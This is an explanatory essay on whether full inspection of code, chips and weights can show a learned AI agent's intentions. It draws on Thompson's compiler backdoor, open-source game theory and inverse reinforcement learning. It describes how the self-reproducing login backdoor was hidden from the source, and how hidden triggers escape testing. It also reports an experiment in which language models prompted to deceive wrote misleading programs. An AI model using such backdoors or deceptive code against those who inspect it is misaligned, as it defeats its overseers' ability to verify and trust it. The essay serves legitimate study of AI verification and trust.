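# Does full transparency of code and hardware reveal a learned agent's intentions?

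## What a complete inspection shows and what must still be inferred

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code, sending messages or spending money, with little human supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's behaviour comes mainly from training on data, and very little of it from rules a programmer wrote. An agent that gets its behaviour this way is called a *learned agent*.

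As companies use agents to act for them, those agents begin to trade, negotiate and divide shared resources with one another, and each has to judge whether the others will keep their promises. People judge this from outside, by record and reputation, but an AI system is a set of files on a machine, and another party could in principle read all of them. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a taxonomy of the ways in which advanced AI systems might bind themselves to agreements, notes that early writing on AI safety often used the idea of two systems checking each other's source code as shorthand for mutual understanding. It also questions whether the idea suits trained systems. The answer depends on what a complete reading would contain and whether the reader could believe it.

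### The trust regress

An inspector reads a program with the help of other programs, and a fault in any of those can hide a fault in the program under inspection. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into a *binary*, the machine instructions that a processor executes. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) is the classic demonstration of the problem and explains how to put a rule into the binary that appears nowhere in the source.

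He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a few lines that made login accept a secret second password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this quickly, so he added another rule that made the compiler insert both rules whenever it compiled its own source. (This requires a program that can reproduce its own text, a well-known programming puzzle.) He then compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting binary and deleted the alterations from the source. Both sources were now clean, but anyone who rebuilt the two programs with that compiler got the secret password back.

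In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Russ Cox (2023) describes getting the original code from Thompson and running it on a simulated 1970s Unix system. The whole attack took 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. After Cox rebuilt everything from clean sources, the password "codenih" still let him log in as the system's administrator. Thompson had once let another group of Unix developers copy the compiler to see whether they would find the backdoor. They noticed that the compiler grew slightly each time it compiled itself, which was a bug in the attack. By Thompson's account, they broke the mechanism without ever learning what it was.

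An inspector can partly defend against a backdoored compiler by compiling the suspect compiler's source with an independent compiler, then compiling the same source again with both the resulting compiler and the suspect. If the independent and suspect compilers are both clean, the two output files will be identical, bit for bit. A match means that both are clean or that both carry the same backdoor, and a shared backdoor is unlikely if different people wrote them.

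But the comparison runs on a chip, which could be compromised too. Thompson pointed out that the trick would work in any program that handles other programs, down to microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside a processor. He thought a well-installed bug there would be "almost impossible to detect". *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a more recent contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, hardened layouts for a modern 7-nanometre process while three specialists tried to insert malicious circuits. Even the highly optimised layouts had some exploitable weakness. This is the *trust regress*, in which each tool used to check a system, whether compiler, operating system or chip, must itself be checked with another tool.

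Suppose, though, that an inspector with far more than human skill has ended the regress by checking the compiler, operating system and chip and settling every doubt of the kind Thompson raised. Nobody is near this in practice. Cox remarks that almost no one checks even whether the binaries of open-source systems match their published source. This deliberately generous assumption rules out forged evidence, which leaves the question of what genuine evidence reveals.

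Under this assumption of *full inspection*, the inspector has:

- every instruction in the agent's binary and in the software beneath it;
- every circuit in the chips, with proof that the chips follow their design;
- every one of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training set and that determine how the model responds to an input;
- certainty that these are the parts now running, and not a clean copy kept for visitors.

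An inspector can also build an exact duplicate of the agent, feed it any input and compute the output. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the duplicate gives a probability for every possible next word. If the inspector also has the random numbers, the duplicate gives the same word as the agent. The inspector would find Thompson's backdoor, because the binary contains an instruction that compares the typed password with a fixed string.

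### Where a learned agent's behaviour sits

This kind of reading works well for conventional software because its rules are written in its code. For example, a program that lends out spare processors overnight would contain a line that releases them once the clock reaches 06:00. Long programs can still be very hard to predict, but each rule is at a specific place in the code, and a programmer can usually explain it.

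The code that runs a language model multiplies matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and does a few other simple operations on the results. No line of it deals with particular subjects such as processors or promises. Carlini wrote a C program of about 3,000 bytes, roughly a page of print, that runs GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) trains and runs a small model in about 200 lines of Python. He called the file "the complete algorithm" and everything else "just efficiency". Commercial systems need a great deal of that efficiency, and the software around them is long. Still, an inspector who verified every byte of such code would mainly learn how the machine multiplies numbers, and the same code would run a different agent if it were given other weights.

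So the inspector has to turn to the weights, which can number more than a trillion. The French company Mistral unveiled its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026). Mistral (2026) gives its size as 1.05 trillion weights and describes it as open-weight, which means that outsiders can obtain the weights. A person reading one weight a second without stopping would need about 33,000 years to read them all. The model uses only about 52 billion weights for any single token (a word or a fragment of one), but even those would take more than 1,600 years to read. A larger model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

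A superhuman inspector could get through the volume. What the numbers mean is a harder matter, and a very small case shows why. *microgpt* (2026), a course walkthrough of Karpathy's program, builds a network up from its basic unit. The unit takes some inputs *x*, multiplies each by a weight *w*, adds a constant *b*, and replaces any negative result with zero:

*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

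A unit with a single input, a weight of 2 and a constant of −3 outputs 0 for an input of 1 and 5 for an input of 4. Its output stays at zero until the input passes 1.5. Anyone who reads the weight and the constant understands the unit completely. In a large model, though, the outputs of units in one layer become inputs to units in the next, so the effect of one weight depends on a great many others.

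The result *a* is an *activation*, one of the intermediate numbers that a network computes while processing an input. Activations change with the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed while the model runs and can be read from its files. An inspector who has only the files must run the model on an input to get any activations.

A training program sets the model's weights automatically. It gives the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next token, and a formula turns the error into a single number, the loss. For each weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After an enormous number of these steps, the model predicts text well. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks that earn a reward. No one writes a tendency such as keeping promises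 into the files, and no line of them contains it. If the finished model tends to keep its promises, that is because weights with this effect scored well during training.

*Reading Made-Up Minds*, an essay on what researchers have found inside neural networks, compares learning to a compiler whose source is data. A software binary is also a mass of numbers, but it was compiled from a source text, whereas a trained network never had one to recover. The essay makes the fair point that being unable to write weights by hand does not mean people cannot understand them. Researchers have already worked out parts of how particular models do particular things, mostly by studying activations, though some now try to read the raw weights as well.

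The remaining ingredient is the *context*, all the input the model has at a given moment. The model processes a conversation as one long document and continues it. The document usually opens with a *system prompt*, standing instructions from the company that runs the agent. Then come the messages so far, any notes the software saved from earlier sessions and reinserts (the agent's *memory*), and whatever the agent's *tools* have returned, such as search results, the contents of a file or a count of free processors. Mistral Large 4 accepts a context of up to a million tokens.

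Context can matter as much as weights. Two copies of one model can negotiate against each other, one for the buyer and one for the seller, because their system prompts name different clients. An inspector with only the weights could not tell which side a copy was on. The inspector can easily be given the present context too, since system prompts and memory are stored as ordinary text. But future messages and tool results do not exist yet, and the inspector cannot test every possibility on its duplicate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a common size, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of just 20 tokens, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The inspector can learn what the agent would do in any situation it thinks to test, but has to generalise from those results to all the others.

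*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* makes a similar point with a worm. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of *C. elegans* and the connections between them, but after years of effort they still can't use the map to explain most of what the worm does. The comparison somewhat understates what an inspector could learn, because a wiring map leaves out how strongly one neuron acts on another, while the inspector has every weight and can run the whole system as often as it likes.

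### Three things that "intention" can mean

The inspector's question determines what it would have to generalise about, and the word "intention" is too vague to specify that question. Suppose two companies each own 500 processors in a shared cluster. Their agents, A and B, agree that either may borrow the other's idle processors overnight and must return them by 06:00. B sends a message saying it will keep the deal. A has fully inspected B and wants to know whether B intends to keep it.

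A may be asking about B's *disposition*, meaning what B would do in each situation it might meet. For example, does B return the processors on an ordinary morning, when its own job is 95 per cent finished at 05:59, or when the log that records returns has stopped working? The evidence here is behaviour. A can put its duplicate of B into these situations and see exactly what it does in each one. But A can't test situations it doesn't think of, and one of these may contain a *trigger*, an input or circumstance that switches on behaviour otherwise absent. The trigger in Thompson's login program was one password among all the strings that a user might type, so random testing would have been very unlikely to find it.

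Or A may want to know what B is trying to achieve. A *represented goal* is an outcome encoded inside the agent that steers its choices, for instance "the processors are back with their owner" or "my client's jobs finish on time". On most mornings both goals lead to the same conduct, so A cannot tell from a long record of punctual returns which of them B has, if either. A would need to find the encoding in B's internal states, change it, and see whether B's choices change to match. *Reading Made-Up Minds* describes the same test for features of language models generally. B may also have no represented goal, and return processors out of something closer to habit, a pattern that training reinforced.

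B's *current plan* is the narrower matter of what B is working towards in the present task. Tonight B may be preparing to return everything at 05:55, or it may be lining up a job that cannot finish before eight. Inspecting the weights cannot show which, since they are the same in either case. The evidence is in tonight's context and activations, including any notes B has written to itself. Models sometimes prepare later steps in a detectable form; *Reading Made-Up Minds* mentions one that settled on a rhyme several tokens before writing the line towards it. Such a reading goes out of date quickly, however. At two in the morning B's client may send a message that a job now has priority over everything else, and B may form a different plan without any change in its weights.

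B's intentions may not match what it later does. B might have the goal of returning the processors and still fail because it confuses two time zones. Or it might sincerely plan to return them but be disposed to drop the plan as soon as a better use turns up. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* defines an agent's ability to commit as the ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself, or its "genuine intentions", but acknowledges that an agent's model of itself may not match what it ends up doing. In that case, A could read B's intentions perfectly and still be wrong about whether B will return the processors by six o'clock.

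### What is at stake for two agents

If A wrongly trusts B, it has no processors for its own work in the morning. If A wrongly distrusts B, its spare processors sit idle all night and both companies lose. The losses are greater when larger parties face the same choice. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* cites standard theories of international relations in which nations cannot avoid conflict indefinitely, even when they would all prefer peace, mainly because they cannot reliably commit to it. Meanwhile, they pay for arms and monitoring, and they forgo trade. Greater transparency also has a drawback, because credible commitments make threats more effective.

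How much A needs to know depends on the deal. For a single loan tonight, knowing B's current plan and testing its conduct a few times might be enough. For a standing arrangement over several years, A needs to know how B is disposed to act in circumstances that neither side can list in advance. If A could identify a goal represented in B, that would be valuable evidence, because it would give A some basis for predicting B's conduct in cases A never tested.

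B has to make the same judgement about A. It might be disposed to return the processors only if it expects A to do the same, in which case A cannot predict what B will do without predicting what B will conclude about A. Two separate inspections are therefore not enough for *mutual assurance*, which is each agent's justified confidence that the other will keep to the arrangement. Game theorists have found a way around this circularity for programs that cooperate by reading each other's source code, but those programs' rules are written in their code, unlike a learned agent's.

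## When agents are programs that read each other's source code

If A and B are ordinary programs, the circularity has a solution. *Open-source game theory* studies programs that receive each other's source code before they act. The setting assumes full inspection, so the field's theorems are the strongest argument that transparency is enough for trust.

The usual test is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose A and B have each borrowed some of the other's processors for one night and will never deal again. Cooperating means returning them at 06:00, and defecting means keeping them. With A's payoff first, the game might look like this:

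| | B returns | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A returns** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A keeps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains by keeping the processors whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B returns what it borrowed, and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. The same holds for B, so both keep them and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both returned them. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. If the game were repeated over many nights, A could punish B the next night for defecting, but here they play only once.

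In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions directly. Here, each company submits a program that reads the source code of the other company's program and then decides whether to return the processors. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither company could gain by changing only its own.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

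Tennenholtz's program compares the opponent's source code with its own. If the two texts are identical it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. (It needs a copy of its own text for this, which a program can produce by the same trick that Thompson used in his compiler.)

If both companies submit this program, the texts match and each company gets 3. If B's company secretly prefers to keep the processors, it has to submit a different program to defect. The texts then no longer match, so A's program defects and B's company can get at most 1. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that this holds for every possible replacement, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

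A also stops cooperating if the other company's program differs from its own in a harmless way, such as an extra space or a renamed variable. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would never match. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call the method "fairly trivial" and cite an earlier objection that it is too fragile for practical use. Transparency makes cooperation possible here but does not guarantee it. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a company facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect itself.

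The comparison also requires no understanding of the code. A program could compare two files of a trillion weights in the same way, and a match would show that B was an exact copy of A without showing what either would do in any particular situation.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. *FairBot* searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch and colleagues call their version DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

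These are formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. They start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. These axioms are enough to reason about software, because any program can be encoded as a number, which turns a claim about its output into a claim in arithmetic. FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that the opponent cooperates. Everything the system proves is true, so no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting when it cooperates.

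FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because that program has a single line, "return C", and a short proof shows that it will cooperate. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because the claim that this program cooperates is false and has no proof.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this outcome is harder to predict. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so a proof would seem to have to show that one proves that the other proves that the first proves, without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, around 95 per cent guessed that the search for a proof would run out and both programs would defect.

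The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □X for "X has a proof". Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove □X → X (if X has a proof, then X is true), then it can prove X itself. For most statements this is no help, since a system can't prove □X → X unless it can already prove X by other means. FairBot is special because its own code makes the implication true. The argument for two FairBots then goes as follows:

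1. Let X be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". According to its source code, FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of X. The system can read this off the code, so it can prove □X → X.
2. Construct a sentence Ψ that means "if this sentence has a proof, then X". A standard result in logic guarantees that such a self-referring sentence exists. In symbols, Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → X).
3. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ has one, which is □Ψ. Ψ and □Ψ together give X. Any proof of Ψ can therefore be extended into a proof of X, or □Ψ → □X. This step uses no facts about FairBot's strategy.
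4. Join this to step 1: □Ψ → □X, and □X → X, so □Ψ → X. But □Ψ → X is exactly what Ψ asserts, so the system has now proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ is true, and Ψ then gives X. The system has proved that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

Each FairBot finds this proof, so it cooperates. The pair is also a program equilibrium. A company that replaces its FairBot still faces a FairBot, which never cooperates with a defector, so the company can't get 5 and the most it can get is 3.

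This removes the fragility of Tennenholtz's program. The two FairBots can differ in variable names, layout or even programming language, as long as each can prove the relevant fact about the other. It also answers the worry about two separate inspections, because a single finite proof covers both programs. Neither has to determine the other's action before that action is settled.

### What a limited search changes

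A FairBot with unlimited time could never be run in practice, because against a defector it would search forever for a proof. A real version needs a limit, such as checking every proof of up to *k* characters and then giving up. It isn't obvious that the argument still holds with this limit, because the system now has to prove things about proofs of limited length, and each step makes the proof longer.

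Critch showed in 2019 that a version of Löb's theorem holds even when proofs are limited in length. In his version, the system must be able to prove, for every limit *k* above some size, that a proof of X within *k* characters would make X true. It follows that X has a proof within *k* characters for all sufficiently large *k*. The proof fits because it only has to mention the limit, and even a limit of one billion takes only ten digits to write. Critch assumed that the work the system needs to verify one of its own proofs is proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues dropped this assumption and proved that a much looser bound, a polynomial of degree 16, is enough.

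Below the threshold, the programs behave differently. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with FairBot's mirror image, CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), playing against a program that always defects. When proofs are limited to 10 characters, even the obvious proof that the opponent defects is too long, so CUPOD cooperates and gets nothing. With a limit of a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. The threshold for two FairBots is unknown, since the theorem shows only that one exists.

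Searching through every string is also impractical, because the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't matter. If the first string each program tries happens to be the proof of mutual cooperation, both finish in a fraction of a second. They conjectured that FairBots with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary computer, and left this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues still work out what their programs do by proving theorems about them, because running the searches would take far too long.

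### Short programs that surprise their readers

Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks like the friendlier of the two designs. It defects only when it has proved that its opponent will defect, so it never exploits anyone. Two CUPODs defect for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both find it.

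Critch and colleagues apply this to human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they reveal their inner workings to each other while each is still prepared to defect when it confidently predicts that the other will, the prediction can fulfil itself and end the cooperation. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions should adopt FairBot's policy before becoming more transparent, which means cooperating once they know that the other side will.

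Another of their programs, CIMCIC, cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision depends on the other's, and CIMCIC also cooperates with FairBot. The results extend to programs that act partly at random, as language models usually do. Suppose each program cooperates with probability *q* once it has proved that the other cooperates with probability at least *q*. The probability that both cooperate is then at least 2*q* − 1, which is 80 per cent if *q* is 90 per cent.

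Even specialists can get arguments of this kind wrong and mispredict a program of a few lines whose complete source code they have. Critch and two colleagues describe a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. In an exercise marked "easy", they ask what it does against a program that always cooperates, and they answer that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against every program. If it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", it defects, which makes the statement true because the "if" part is false. Proving the statement would therefore make it true, and for a large enough *k*, Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists whatever the opponent does.

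Duclaux and colleagues guard against such mistakes with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Lean's central component, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows. Their formalisation is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, but the kernel checks their work the same way it would check a person's. Human readers must still judge ten definitions, such as what counts as a program and how to measure the length of a proof.

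They also proved that when FairBot meets CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, which Critch and colleagues had conjectured but couldn't prove. Swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof in the system gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns FairBot's code into CUPOD's, so the two programs must play opposite actions against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

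Duclaux and colleagues could decide 69 of the 78 possible pairings among the twelve programs in their full table. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic. One of them pairs FairBot with a program that cooperates with everyone except an exact copy of CUPOD. That program searches for a proof that FairBot is CUPOD, finds none and cooperates. FairBot should therefore cooperate as well, but it must first find a proof that the other program will cooperate, which requires proving that a search of length *k* finds nothing. Nobody knows whether such a proof fits into *k* characters. The same problem determines whether PrudentBot, a stricter relative of FairBot that also requires its opponent to defect against unconditional defectors, will cooperate with its own copy. In these cases both programs are short and fully public, but current mathematics does not settle what they will do.

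### How much the programs have to see

Existence proofs leave open whether anyone would end up cooperating, since mutual defection is always an equilibrium too. Duclaux and colleagues examined this with a library of eight programs, among them FairBot, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. They used slightly different payoffs from the table above, with 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. (Two of the pairings depend on the unsolved problem, and the figures here assume that the doubtful proofs do not fit.)

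The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, the players always cooperate, and in the second, they always defect. The third group has a single equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random among three programs and both cooperate with probability 11/18. FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chooses it with probability at least 1/9.

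They then simulated populations in which a program's share grows when it earns more than average. Every random starting mixture they tried ended in full cooperation. Unconditional cooperators often survived alongside FairBot, but defectors could invade a population made up only of unconditional cooperators. No program in the library could do better against a population of FairBots than FairBot itself. In a variant with ten programs, 97.5 per cent of the populations reached full cooperation.

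With partial transparency, each program receives only a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this signal removes, from 0 to 1. They also gave each program a level of caution, the minimum probability of facing a program it would cooperate with that it needs in order to cooperate. Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With a caution of 0.8 and signals based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population cooperated fully at 0.48. With a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

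These numbers are for eight particular programs and would change with a different library, but a theorem in the same paper is more general. Suppose B's company can always replace its program with one that behaves differently but that A cannot distinguish from the original. A cannot respond to the change, so B's company will make whatever change suits it. If A's company can do the same, and neither company randomises over programs, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues give external testing as an example. If A observes only how B behaves on a set of test inputs, B's company can change B's behaviour on all other inputs.

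Full inspection removes this obstacle, since A can see every change to B's code or weights. But A must also tell which changes matter. Tennenholtz's program avoids the problem by treating every change as a betrayal, and FairBot solves it by working out what the changed program will do. FairBot's solution works for learned agents only if A can work out what B will do from B's weights.

### The assumption behind the theorems

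All of the proof-based results depend on a decision rule short enough to reason about. The first step of the FairBot argument, "if it finds a proof, it cooperates", comes from a line of the source code. Critch and colleagues say that FairBot rewards only what they call legible cooperation. If an opponent is going to cooperate but its code is too complicated for FairBot to analyse within its limit, FairBot defects.

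A learned agent is close to an extreme case of tangled code, and nobody has a general method for finding short proofs about what a large network will do. FairBot would most likely find no proof that such an agent will cooperate, so it would defect, even if the agent was going to cooperate and all its weights were visible.

Critch and colleagues give some reason to think the results could apply more widely. Their argument requires agents that can derive beliefs from other beliefs, represent those derivations and estimate how much effort each one takes. They expect any highly general reasoner to have these abilities, whether or not it uses formal logic. They also sketch an agreement between two human institutions that have inspected each other's policies, culture and staff. Each is known to cooperate once it concludes that the other will, so a signed statement that both will cooperate is self-fulfilling.

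This is plausible, and a language model can follow such an argument. But inspection must first establish that each side is disposed to cooperate when it reaches that conclusion. An inspector can read this disposition from one line of FairBot's code, but has to find it some other way in a learned agent. Duclaux and colleagues say model weights could serve as a "program" in their definitions, but they describe their programs as toys and say much remains to be done to connect them to large neural networks.

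### Parameters in place of source code

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, try to bring the theory closer to trained systems by replacing source code with numbers. Each player chooses a list of parameters, and a fixed formula turns both players' parameters into each player's probability of cooperating. In the simplest version each player has a single parameter, θ, and the first player's probability of cooperating is

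*p*₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The *coupling* γ sets how strongly a player's behaviour responds to the other's parameter. At γ = 0 the players ignore each other's parameters, as in an ordinary game. The second player's formula is the same with the two parameters exchanged.

The players learn much as a network does in training. Each repeatedly shifts its own parameter a little in the direction that raises its own payoff. Suppose both start at θ = 0, where each cooperates half the time, and use the payoffs in the table above. If the first player raises θ₁ slightly, it cooperates more often, and this costs it something. But the second player's behaviour responds to θ₁, so it cooperates more often as well, and this brings the first player a gain. Adding the two effects gives the slope of the first player's payoff:

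(−3 + 7γ) / 8

The slope is positive when γ is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. Above that value two selfish learners that start near the midpoint move towards cooperation, and below it they move towards defection. For any game of this type with R + T − P − S above zero, the threshold is

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, T for exploiting a cooperator, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited. In a harsher Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 6 and P = 2, it rises to 5/7. Simulations of four games, with 20 random starts for each value of γ, switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted points.

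Agents can learn to cooperate even when cooperation is not an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues checked the point where both parameters are at their maximum and both players almost always cooperate. At γ = 0.7, well above the threshold, a player could gain about one point by lowering its parameter while the other player's stayed fixed. At γ = 1.5, neither player could gain this way, so full cooperation was an equilibrium.

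They also tried a version with a small neural network in the formula. Its hidden layer has four units, which comes to 20 weights by the definitions in the paper. Each player also has its own θ and two numbers for its sensitivity to its own parameter and to the other's, making 23 in all. Mistral Large 4 has about 45 billion times as many. The network is built so that it can't affect the players' incentives at the midpoint, which is why the threshold formula still holds there.

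When the players learned all 23 numbers, the result depended on their starting values. Players that began with enough sensitivity to each other reached high joint payoffs, but those that began with none did not reliably learn to cooperate, even though the formula allowed it. This fits a 2020 experiment by Hutter in which, according to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not settle on cooperative equilibria. An agent that can see another agent's parameters may still not learn a useful response to them.

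The model is proof that transparency can change the outcome of selfish learning when the players are made of numbers and have no readable rules. It is less informative about what an inspector could learn from those numbers, because a higher θ means more cooperation by definition and the formula builds in each player's response to the other's θ. Neither player has to work out what a parameter means, which would be most of the work of inspecting a real network. Todorov and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are idealised. As next steps, they name partial or noisy transparency, and proofs of particular properties in place of full disclosure.

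### Language models that write the programs

Another way to bring learned agents into the theory is to let them write the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can predict what a program will do from its source code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from an existing software library. For each one, the model read the code and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the programs to get the correct answers.

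A strategy called `TitForTat` gives a good deal away by its name, so they also prepared two disguised versions of the code. In one they removed the comments and replaced the class names, and in the other they scrambled every name in the program. These are some of the results, in per cent correct:

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
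| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

The first two are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and the other five were prompted to reason step by step. That instruction made a large difference. Without it, Mistral Small scored only 40.2 per cent on the original code. The stronger models' scores fell little when the names were removed, so these models were evidently following the programs' logic. All the models were worse at judging strategies that act partly at random.

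Even so, the best model misjudged about one program in eight, though the question concerned only a single opponent and running the program would answer it immediately. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. The result is still good evidence that learned agents can read short strategic programs well enough to make use of them.

In the second experiment, copies of Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. A match had ten stages. At each stage both agents submitted a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Each program received its opponent's code as an input. Before writing its next program, each agent could also read the opponent's previous one and the history of play. The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses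 two points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three objectives in their prompts:

- *payoff maximisers* had only to score as many points as possible;
- *cooperative* agents had to maximise their score without deceiving or exploiting the opponent;
- *deceptive* agents had to maximise their score and use deception where it helped, including code that misled its reader.

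Another language model, GPT-4o, then classified how each new program responded to the opponent's last one. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's tactics and rarely tried to exploit anyone. They also did most of the copying of opponents' logic. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to write feints (programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead) with any frequency. The payoff maximisers switched between exploitation and defence as it suited them. These labels depend on one model's judgement, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact proportions.

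The deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents. They and the payoff maximisers took some advantage of the cooperative agents, whose losses were moderate. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate a changing population, payoff maximisers took over completely in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, even though the agents could read each other's programs.

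The programs also analysed the opponent's code most at the first stage of a match and much less afterwards, when they relied more on how the opponent had played. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs became simpler too, and the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Each agent could read the program its opponent had submitted, but it could not see the opponent's prompt, which contained the objective, or any reading of the weights and activations of the model that wrote the program. Before writing any code, each agent also described its strategy in plain English. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave this description to GPT-4o for the classification but did not show it to the other player. They present the use of code as an advantage of the method, since code is open to inspection in a way that weights are not.

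Only a program's code matters during the ten rounds it controls, so an agent that hands a deal over to it can make a promise that others can check. But the model can submit a different program at the next stage. Suppose A reads B's latest program and finds plain tit-for-tat. A cooperative agent would write that program, and so would a payoff maximiser that had noticed how well it scores. A can therefore predict every move this program will make without knowing which kind of agent will write the next one.

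## Why a fully known mechanism can fit many goals

A has no short proof of what B will do, so it must use B's goal to predict B's behaviour in situations it hasn't tested. This is hard because many goals fit the same behaviour, there is too much behaviour to examine in full, and the goal can change with the text in B's context. Full inspection resolves only part of each difficulty, and that part differs among the three.

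### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The mathematics of goals and behaviour comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each situation, and a *policy* π specifies which action the agent takes in each situation. Normally a developer chooses the reward function, and training searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to recover the reward function from the policy.

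Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and follows its policy from then on, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. A reward function fits the policy if

Q(*s*, π(*s*)) ≥ Q(*s*, *a*) for every situation *s* and every action *a*,

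which means that no departure from the policy would pay. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test for any policy at all, because both sides are then zero. If two reward functions pass, so does their sum. An observer who sees perfect behaviour is therefore left with a whole family of possible goals.

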